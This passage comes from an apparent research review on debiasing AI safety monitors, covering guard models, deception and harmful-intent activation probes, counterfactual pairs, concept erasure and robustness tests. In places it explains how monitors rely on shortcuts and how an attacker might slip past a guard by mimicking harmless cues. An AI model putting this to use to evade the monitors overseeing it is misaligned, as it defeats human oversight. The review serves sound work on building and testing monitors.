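A good twin also keeps the topic, length and format of the original, which weakens the links between these features and the label. Unlike group DRO and erasure, this doesn't require the developer to list the features in advance.

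### Edited reviews and sentences

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that their labels changed. For a review, a worker had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. A review of a horror film was still about a horror film after the edit, so genre could no longer predict whether a review was positive.

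They trained a small recurrent network on 1,707 original reviews, on the 1,707 revised versions, or on both.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones, which is good evidence that it had relied on features the workers didn't change. Training on both sets largely fixed this. However, the combined set was twice as large, and the revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews. The revised reviews also seem to have been easier to classify, perhaps because the workers added obvious cues.

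BERT handled the revised film reviews better, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on SNLI pairs whose premise had changed. A classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly, but did about as well as guessing when trained on the combined data. This partly follows from the design, since the same hypothesis now appeared with different premises and different labels. The result shows that the revised pairs removed the clue from this dataset, but not that a model trained on them would ignore similar clues elsewhere.

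When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by less for long reviews. There are many ways to flip a label, and a single edit gives the model an example of only one.

### When the edits cover too little

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues later gave a theoretical account of why such pairs help. According to Joshi and He, Kaushik and colleagues also found that adding noise to the edited words hurts a model more than adding noise to other words, so the edited words do matter. Joshi and He object that some unedited words matter too, and that the pairs can teach a model to ignore them.

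The argument uses a linear model with three groups of features: r₁ and r₂, which genuinely depend on the label, and a shortcut s. Each group has its own μ, and its features average +μ for one label and −μ for the other. An ideal edit moves every genuine feature to the other label's average and leaves s unchanged. Across the original and edited examples, s then has the same average under both labels, so least-squares training gives it no weight. But if the editors change only r₁, then r₂ also has the same average under both labels, and training gives it no weight either.

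Such a model can do worse than one trained without any pairs. For a case where the shortcut is as strong as the genuine features combined, Joshi and He calculate that pairs do harm when the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal. (Solving the model's equations directly gives 50%.)

They then tested the idea on SNLI by sorting the workers' edits by type. Every training set had 1,400 examples, either ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 originals with their 700 edited versions. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on different types of edit.

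| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with whole phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and often hurt it on others. The largest drop was 14 points, when a model trained on insertions was tested on changes to negation. Training on replacements of whole phrases transferred better, probably because these cover many smaller kinds of edit. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

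The edited pairs beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, and they helped less with a stronger starting model. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with the pairs and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the noise. RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored 70.0% with the pairs and 73.8% with ordinary data.

The pairs also strengthened the negation shortcut. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On MultiNLI examples that contain negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

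*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from another size-matched test. Adding edited examples improved accuracy on other datasets, but so did adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and the edited examples sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets. The improvement rose with the variety of word sequences in the data. If editing takes as long as writing from scratch, paying crowd workers for edits to use as training data has no obvious value, according to the paper.

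Requiring small edits may limit how much counterfactual examples help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. On most datasets from outside the training domain, these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than crowd workers' minimal edits did. Training on the workers' edits still gave better results on other human-written edits, perhaps only because the training and test examples resembled each other.

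These results are a reason for caution about training monitors on edited examples, but they may be too pessimistic. Ordinary SNLI examples already vary in many useful ways, so it is hard to improve on them by editing. But adding 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions to a monitor's training set would add hardly any harmless prompts with alarming words, which are the examples the monitor needs.

### A guard model built on flipped pairs

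*HaloGuard 1.0* uses flipped pairs on the largest scale. Its safety policy has 2,940 subcategories, with a harmless counterpart for every harmful one. Each counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but gives the request one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal, historical, journalistic, clinical or detection work. For example, a request for help with arson might become a question about how investigators recognize accelerants.

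The full dataset contains about 1.26 million prompts, 97% of them for training. Harmful prompts make up 35% of the dataset, harmless prompts close to a policy boundary 48%, and general harmless prompts 17%. The developers also steered the general harmless prompts toward the vocabulary of harmful ones, which addresses the problem in the second row of the table, where ordinary harmless prompts preserved part of the word's correlation. They put a prompt, its counterpart and all their translations in the same split of the data, so that the guard doesn't score higher on the test by recognizing a topic it saw in training.

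The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 over seven English benchmarks. The best competing open guard, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The smaller HaloGuard model had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, has a false-positive rate of 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another.

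These scores don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the developers did not train a version without them or one with the same number of unpaired prompts. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, policy and disguised attacks, and its training data includes phrasing taken from the training sets of four of the seven benchmarks.

The false-positive rate was much higher on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages. The smaller guard flagged 22.1% of the harmless English prompts there, and the larger one flagged 16.1%. Each missed only 0.3% of the harmful ones, so a higher threshold for flagging would probably remove some false alarms without missing many more harmful prompts. Labeling errors probably explain few of HaloGuard's false alarms overall. When the developers reviewed failures on their English benchmarks against their own policy, they attributed 77%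 of the apparent misses to labeling errors, but only 3% of the false alarms.

HaloGuard also shows how augmentation can create a shortcut. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating both the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair reduced the problem, but the smaller guard still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages. The developers blame thin coverage, which resulted partly from translation models refusing to translate some of the harmful prompts.

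### Pairs for activation probes

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes failed once certain words were removed, and proposes flipped pairs as a remedy. Its method, Contrastive Intent Probing, trains a probe on paired harmful and harmless prompts. In a pilot study, the probe was substantially more robust than standard probes on pairs that share a vocabulary. This pilot is weak evidence about other types of prompts, especially since training on one kind of edit transferred poorly to another on SNLI.

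There is a simple reason to expect some benefit from pairs. Let x₁ be the activations for a harmful prompt and x₀ those for its harmless twin. One way to train a probe on pairs is to minimize

ln(1 + exp(−w·(x₁ − x₀)))

This loss falls as the harmful prompt's score rises above its twin's. Any feature that contributes equally to both activation vectors cancels in the subtraction, so the loss doesn't train the probe to put weight on it. Ordinary training on the same prompts guarantees this only if the pairs balance the feature across the whole dataset. But the difference still includes the effect of the words that changed, so the probe may learn to detect "person" and "Python process" instead of intent. The constant b also cancels, so the developer has to set the threshold with other data.

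Deception probes allow a stricter kind of pair, in which the text being scored is identical. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They presented the same factual statement as a model's reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations on the reply which instruction had preceded it. They left out the reply's last five tokens so that the probe could not use whether the finished statement was true.

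The vocabulary of the reply can't separate the two classes here, but probe performance depended far more on the choice of instructions than on the choice of statements. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the set of facts explained 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

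The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates what a developer could expect because the pairs were picked using the test results. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Experiments on synthetic data also suggest that matching the instructions to a known type of deception often helps.

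Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the pairs capture deceptive intent rather than content. The probe may instead detect traces of the instruction itself. Those traces would also depend on the instruction's wording, and they would be absent when a model deceives without being instructed to. The researchers did not compare pairs with unpaired training data, so the experiment shows that the choice of contrast matters, but not that pairs are better than other data.

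### Pairs for small judges

A judge is a language model that decides whether a reply meets a written criterion, so a judge with a safety criterion is a text-based monitor. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, including criminal content and harmful content. For each labeled reply, one language model wrote another reply to the same query, meant to have the opposite label. A second model had to confirm the difference with the two replies shown in both orders. Each judge then trained jointly on scoring one reply and choosing which of two replies meets the criterion. In use, it scores one reply at a time.

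Adding the pairs raised the average macro-F1 (the mean of the two labels' F1 scores) from 87.9 to 90.4. The gain was 1.9 points for criminal content and 1.0 for harmful content, though the gain for harmful content was about the size of the variation between runs. A judge trained only on the pairs averaged 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Learning which of two replies is better evidently did not teach the judge which label to give a single reply.

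The combined training sets were also almost twice as large, with 2,684 examples instead of 1,400 for harmful content. Zangooei and colleagues did not test a judge trained on the same number of additional single replies, and they trained each version with only one random seed. The gain may come from the pairs, but more training data of any kind might have had the same effect.

### Marks left by the generator

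Zangooei and colleagues intend the two replies to have the same style and length and differ only in whether they meet the criterion, but their own example doesn't achieve this. For a query about how to pickpocket a stranger, the original reply gives a few conditions for succeeding, while the generated one begins "I cannot and will not provide instructions" and gives advice on protecting belongings. A judge could separate the two by recognizing a stock refusal. Feng and colleagues found that the refusals in WildGuardMix provide the same clue.

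Generated text is most likely to introduce such marks when it appears under only one label. *SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) created flipped pairs of images by editing unsafe images to make them safe. The researchers avoided making safe images unsafe because the results looked less realistic. Every safe image in a pair is therefore edited, and a guard trained on the pairs could learn to detect traces of editing. The dataset is still useful for testing. Eight general-purpose models were mostly 3 to 5 points less accurate on the pairs than on ordinary images, and their most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. Helbling and colleagues also report that the pairs help small image guards learn from few examples.

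HaloGuard's developers took more precautions. They generate both prompts of a pair in a single request, in the same style and modeled on real user messages. They add disguises, such as role-play or a block of code, to harmful and harmless prompts alike. The legitimate purposes in the harmless prompts could still create a shortcut. If those prompts mention statutes, agencies and investigations more often than the harmful ones, an attacker might get past the guard by mentioning them too. A developer can check for this by training a word-only model on the finished pairs. If the model can distinguish the harmful prompt in a pair from the harmless one, the words it relies on may be new shortcuts.

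Edited examples can also end up with the wrong label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and 9% of the sentence pairs. Automatic image editing was far less reliable. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, 72% of the edits failed an automatic check and people rejected 23% of the rest, which left only about a fifth. Such errors don't always matter for training. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) found similar performance on matching images to captions with and without the examples that people had judged to be wrong. Errors in safety data could do more damage if they all favour the same label. For example, if an edited request is labelled harmless but still asks for usable instructions, the monitor learns to let such requests through.

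Coverage is harder to check, because nobody can inspect the prompts that a generator didn't produce. HaloGuard's long list of subcategories helps it cover more topics, but its harmless counterparts still cover only nine kinds of purpose. The SNLI results suggest that adding a tenth kind would help more than adding thousands of examples of the first nine.

### The missing comparison

*CORE* (2022) creates counterfactual examples by retrieving and editing text, and as a basic control it compares them with the same number of extra ordinary examples. For a monitor, a fairer comparison would be with harmless prompts that contain alarming words but aren't paired with a harmful version.

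In Karne's experiment, unpaired prompts from OR-Bench taught a guard to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. This gives a reason to expect pairs to do better, because harmless twins written in the same style as the harmful prompts would have removed that clue. Researchers could test this by training two guards on the same harmful prompts and the same number of harmless prompts with alarming words, but writing the harmless prompts as twins for only one guard.

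## How can we tell removal from hiding?

The most reliable evidence of removal is that the monitor's decisions stay the same when someone swaps the shortcut word, and that it also performs well on words and datasets not used in the debiasing. Checking whether the word is still detectable in the monitor's features is less informative, because features can encode a word that the monitor doesn't use.

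### Encoding, use and behavior

Three properties are easy to confuse:

- **Encoding:** a new classifier can detect the word from the monitor's features.
- **Use:** the monitor's score depends on the word.
- **Behavior:** the monitor's decision changes when someone replaces the word and keeps the intent.

| Monitor | Do the features encode the word? | Does the score use it? | Does swapping it change the decision? |
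|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with weights perpendicular to the word's effect | Yes | No | No |
| Probe that gives the word a small weight | Yes | Yes | Only near the threshold |
| Probe on features erased by LEACE, fitted to unbalanced data | Not to a linear classifier | Yes, as a sign of safety | For about a third of harmful prompts |

The last row comes from the earlier two-coordinate example with noise. After erasure, a prompt's score was 1.6 lower with the word than without it, so adding the word to a harmful prompt would turn a correct flag into a miss 34% of the time.

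Models often encode properties they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that language inference models encode linguistic properties the task doesn't require. In synthetic tasks, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were random noise in the data.

### Measuring how strongly features encode a word

A classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of what features encode, because a flexible classifier can memorize answers that the features barely reveal. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from a language model's features, then trained classifiers on the same features with a random tag for each word. At the lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones.

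They propose measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the features. To apply their "online code" to a shortcut word, the label is whether a text contains the word:

1. Send the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Train a classifier on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A label costs −log₂p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it.
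4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent.

If the features reveal the word clearly, the classifier learns it from a few examples and the later blocks need few bits. In the part-of-speech experiment, the real tags took 173,000 bits at the lowest layer and the random tags took 302,000, so code length correctly separated the two tasks, which accuracy had not done.

Compression is the number of bits it takes to send every label without predictions, divided by the length of the online code in bits. Sending yes-or-no labels for 1,000 prompts without predictions takes 1,000 bits. If the online code is 250 bits long, compression is 4.

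### Less reliance, more encoding

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used compression to examine models trained with product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, froze it, and trained a linear classifier to detect from BERT's features whether the premise contained every word in the hypothesis. They also tested each model on the HANS pairs where this overlap is misleading. The table shows averages over five training runs.

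| Model | Compression | Accuracy at detecting overlap | Accuracy on misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before language inference training | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT partner | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT partner | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

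The model trained with debiased focal loss relies less on overlap than the ordinary model but encodes it more strongly. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that improved more on the hard examples also had higher compression, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

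Debiasing does not always increase compression. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. The increase was also much smaller for a list of 27 negative words, which resembles a list of alarming words more than overlap does. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence, compression rose only from 2.97 to 3.31 in the best debiased model.

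One possible explanation is that a model has to represent a shortcut to correct for it. To recognize that "kill" is harmless in "kill a Python process", a monitor's features may need to encode both the word and its context. Training against a biased partner may also teach the main model when the partner is wrong, which requires information about the shortcut. Alternatively, the model may have learned the shortcut partly in reverse, and accuracy on the misleading pairs can't rule that out.

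It is less likely that the debiased models encode more bias because their features improved in general. Mendelson and Belinkov measured nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found mostly small differences between the debiased models and the ordinary one. They think the extra encoding of bias is not necessarily harmful, but conclude that unbiased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased features.

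### Removing the measurement instead of the shortcut

Debiasing can also leave a shortcut in place while removing the one sign of it that developers measure. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both measure a word's bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he", and both greatly reduce that measure for words that should be neutral.

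Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted them into two clusters by similarity, without using gender labels. The clusters still matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias of those words with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

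The bias remained because words kept most of their old neighbors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, an eraser fitted to "kill" could leave "stab" and "strangle" close together in a monitor's features, and a probe could use what they share. The experiment shows that the embeddings still encode gender, but not that any particular classifier would use it.

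### When a probe guides the removal

Removal can also fail because the classifier that guides it uses the wrong features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier trained to detect a shortcut may use features of the main task, even when the shortcut's own features would give perfect accuracy.

For example, suppose a prompt's harm coordinate is 1 if it is harmful and −1 if not. Its word coordinate is 1 or −1 when the word agrees with the label, but 2 or −2 when it doesn't (positive if the word is present). The word coordinate alone identifies the word perfectly. Yet the max-margin classifier for the word gives it a weight of 2/3 and gives harm a weight of 1/3, because harm helps with the prompts closest to the boundary. Projecting out this direction, as iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does, leaves only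 multiples of

2 × harm − word

A monitor that used only the harm coordinate would now treat the word as a sign of safety. A second round of INLP would leave nothing.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the shortcut, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. Erasing the shortcut should not affect such a classifier. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was negation, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for erasure. Stopping erasure early is not a safe remedy, because in a synthetic task the classifier depended on the shortcut more when accuracy first began to fall than it had before erasure.

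Adversarial removal also failed. It reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, made no significant difference on two Twitter datasets, and made a clean classifier start using the shortcut. The adversary's accuracy is not enough to detect these failures. If the label and shortcut match in 80% of examples, a classifier can predict the shortcut with 80% accuracy from legitimate features alone, so 80% accuracy is possible whether or not removal succeeded.

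Researchers often erase a property and, if accuracy falls, infer that the model used it. These results undermine that test because accuracy fell for the clean classifiers too. LEACE doesn't need a trained classifier to choose its directions, but it can also be destructive. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used it to erase shortcuts from BERT's features, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points.

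### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

A monitor may really stop using one shortcut but rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with composite images in which the task was to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

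They then applied debiasing methods with labels for only one of the two shortcuts. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below the average on familiar data when only the background or only the object was misleading. A negative number means accuracy was above that average.

| Method | Background labeled: background misleads | Background labeled: object misleads | Object labeled: background misleads | Object labeled: object misleads |
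|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Balancing the groups, by subsampling | −1.3 | 36.4 | 60.2 | −2.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 9.8 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

Every method reduced reliance on the labeled shortcut and increased reliance on the unlabeled one. Subsampling more than tripled the damage from the unlabeled shortcut. Last-layer retraining, the method most like fitting a probe, increased that damage by only about a fifth to a quarter, but also did the least to correct the labeled shortcut.

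With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO reduced both drops, to 10.9 and 3.6 points. Just Train Twice, which guesses the groups instead of using labels, made the object shortcut worse when its first round lasted one pass through the data, and the background shortcut worse when it lasted two, because the network learned the background first.

These are images with artificially strong shortcuts, so the numbers may not carry over to text. But something similar happened in text when Karne's guard model learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. Fomin found a comparable trade-off in activation probes. Removing 16 directions that identified a prompt's source dataset improved detection by 21.4 points on one unseen collection of prompt injections and reduced it by 34.4 on another. Across all the datasets, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no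 difference.

### What removal means for an activation probe

The monitored model's weights stay fixed, so it will go on encoding the word, which it may need to answer the user. For an activation probe, removal can therefore only mean that the readout, the calculation that turns activations into a score, doesn't use the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns that the monitored model's own later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect.

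To test the readout directly, Klein (2026, *Decodability Is Not Validity*) trained many linear probes on the fixed activations of two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. One task was to detect negative product reviews, and the shortcut was whether the reviewer used first-person words such as "I" or "my". The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. Klein then edited reviews to add or remove these words while keeping the opinion the same.

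On the 7-billion-parameter model, the edits moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 11% to 22% of the average gap between negative and positive reviews. In another task, where the probes scored a restaurant's service, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of the gap. AUROC did not reliably identify the probes that depended on the shortcut. Across tasks and models, its rank correlation with sensitivity to the edits ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

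Training on data where the shortcut and the label were unrelated mostly eliminated the systematic shift. Erasing the shortcut before fitting the probe reduced the shift in the first-person task from 17% to 7%. Without erasure, Klein reduced it to 11% by choosing the probe with the best AUROC on examples where the shortcut contradicted the label. This selection requires shortcut labels but no edited texts. AUROC on those examples shouldn't serve as the final test, because a probe that used the shortcut in reverse would also score well.

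### A battery of tests

Four tests together provide much better evidence than any one of them.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new classifier to detect the word from the monitor's scores, within each label | Scores still vary with the word or something that accompanies it | Scores no longer reveal the word to that kind of classifier |
| Swap the word and keep the intent | The decision depends on the word or something else the edit changed | The monitor ignores the tested words in the tested contexts |
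| Test alarming words left out of the debiasing | The correction covers only the listed words | The correction extends to similar words |
| Hold out whole datasets | The monitor relies on something specific to its training data, or the labeling standards differ | Remaining shortcuts do little damage on data like this |

One test is whether a new classifier can relearn the shortcut. For a linear probe, this classifier should receive the probe's score rather than the activations, which will almost always reveal the word. Since the score is a single number, the test only requires calculating the AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks prompts with the word above those without it. The AUROC should be near 0.5 among harmless prompts and also among harmful ones. Testing each group separately checks for conditional independence, which a perfect monitor satisfies, rather than marginal independence.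 For a guard model, a new classifier trained on its internal features can show whether they still encode the word, but not whether the guard uses it.

**Swapping words** is the most direct test of behavior, but every edit risks changing more than the word. Klein therefore also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between classes. Swapping a shortcut word should move a monitor's score no more than these harmless edits do. The developer should report the average size of the shifts as well as the net shift, because increases and decreases can cancel. For probes of restaurant service trained on balanced data, the median net shift was 7% of the gap, but the median absolute shift was 25%.

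Swaps can also show that a suspicious correlation does no harm. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose patterns that might predict the labels in MultiNLI and kept ten that did. They then edited each pattern out of examples, aiming to keep the correct answer the same. The edits showed that BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa used six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but neither model used it. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct answer, so a small share of the edits in a large test will be wrong.

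Before debiasing, the developer should hold some alarming words out of the groups, the eraser, the word-only model and the counterfactual pairs. If false alarms then fall for "kill" but not for the held-out word "strangle", the method has corrected the monitor's reaction to the listed words but not to violent vocabulary in general. The list may also miss the most important shortcuts. On Civil Comments, the ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults, and none referred to the demographic groups that make the dataset difficult. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to find patterns that covered six of the eight groups. Retraining BERT's last layer with those patterns gave 71.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 64.8% using the single words.

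**Holding out datasets.** Only testing on held-out datasets can reveal a substitute shortcut that the developer hasn't listed. The developer should hold out similar datasets together, since a monitor can learn clues from one that also work on another. Fomin's probes caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each dataset was held out separately, but 44.6% when the whole category of harmful requests was missing from training. Results for each dataset matter as much as the average, which can hide a large improvement on one and a large decline on another.

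To judge the size of a failure, the developer needs a monitor that could not have learned the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues train one on examples with a single value of the shortcut, such as prompts that all lack the word. They then compare accuracy on the small groups, where the shortcut misleads:

spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

Here A is the tested monitor's accuracy and A* is the clean monitor's. If the clean monitor is right 85% of the time and the debiased one 68%, the score is 0.20, whereas a monitor that always followed the word would score 1. But a monitor that had learned to predict the opposite of what the word suggests could be 100% accurate on the small groups and still score only 0.18, so the developer also has to check that accuracy has not dropped sharply on the large groups.

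## Which methods carry over to activation probes?

Of the five families of methods, only erasure and counterfactual data appear to have been tested directly on activation probes. The case for the other three rests on theory and on evidence from related classifiers. The largest measured gains for probes come from other changes: how the probe combines its scores for different tokens, which directions it may use, and the text the model processes just before the probe takes its input. Most of these gains have not been shown to come from less reliance on lexical shortcuts.

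### Fixed features, many dimensions and many tokens

A probe can use only the information already in the activations, but that information is usually enough. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of their ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, while the standard probe, trained on other data, averaged 0.689. Part of that gap may come from shortcuts specific to each dataset, but the activations clearly separate the classes.

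Probes also tend to have far more inputs than training examples, so group DRO and product of experts need early stopping or a penalty on large weights. For example, Natarajan and colleagues' standard training set has about 200 facts, while each activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers.

Finally, many probes score every token and must then pool the scores into one, unlike a guard model that reads the whole text before answering. Averaging the scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long text, while taking the maximum means that a single alarming word can determine the result.

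### The five families

| Method | What it needs | What it changes in a probe | Direct test on a language model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | Several environments that contain both labels and differ in the shortcut's strength | The weights | Apparently none; the nearest is toxicity detection on fixed sentence features |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training and validation prompt, and strong regularization | The weights | Apparently none; Klein tested training on balanced data |
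| Product of experts | A calibrated word-only model and enough prompts that it gets wrong | The weights | Apparently none |
| Adversarial removal and erasure | A label for the word and prompts from all four groups | The inputs | Yes, for erasure; it reduced Klein's probes' sensitivity to first-person words |
| Counterfactual data | Pairs that differ in one controlled respect | The training examples | Yes, but without a comparison against the same amount of unpaired data |

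Group DRO needs group labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists as a disadvantage, but a word list can supply them. With a linear probe, balancing the groups may work as well as group DRO and is simpler to try first.

Erasure has to remove more than the direction one probe uses. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for separate categories of harm on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate. The paper suggests that the categories may occupy a nonlinear space, but several redundant linear directions would also explain the result. If the models encode words with the same redundancy, removing one probe's direction will leave them detectable. LEACE avoids this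 problem, though Ying and colleagues' experiments on truth probes show that erasure can also change which domains a probe transfers to.

A probe trained on pairs that rule out lexical shortcuts in the scored text can still transfer poorly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five deception probes on pairs with identical replies, where only the system prompt made a reply honest or deceptive. Three of the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs. On the AI Liar dataset, where the replies are also identical, all but one of the five scored above 0.95. On role-playing scenarios, where the content of the reply makes it deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706. Model size may partly explain the low score, since a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on the same scenarios with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

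### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed how a probe pools its scores during training. They started from SWiM, the probe in Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers, which scores text as it arrives. SWiM averages the token scores z over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) Σ zₜ₋ₖ, for k = 0 to 15

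SWiM's training loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, and He et al. suspected that this taught the probe to react to isolated technical terms. The training data already included many harmless examples from the relevant fields, but these had not been enough to prevent the problem.

Their first change, Top-K pooling, averages the K highest windows:

z_seq = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, over the K windows with the highest z̄ₜ

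Training applies the usual loss to z_seq, with K = 8. To see the intended effect, suppose a harmless conversation and a harmful one each have 3,000 windows. In the harmless conversation, two windows score 4 and the rest score −3. In the harmful one, 40 windows score 2 and the rest score −3.

| Pooling | Harmless conversation | Harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest window | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Average of all windows | −3.00 | −2.93 |
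| Average of the top eight | −1.25 | 2.00 |

The maximum ranks the two conversations in the wrong order, and the average barely separates them. Top-K separates them clearly. However, the example overstates how well Top-K works, because neighboring windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 windows, so one word with an extreme score can raise all eight windows that Top-K uses.

The second change, segment variance regularization (SegVar), penalizes spikes. It gives each window a weight pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/τ), where σ converts a score into a probability and τ = 2, and computes the weighted average and variance of the window scores:

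μ = Σ pₜz̄ₜ / Σ pₜ

SegVar = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

The full training loss is

L = L_TopK + λ(1 − y)·SegVar

with λ = 0.01. Since y is 1 for harmful text, the penalty applies only to harmless text. Applying it to harmful text as well reduced performance, probably because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places.

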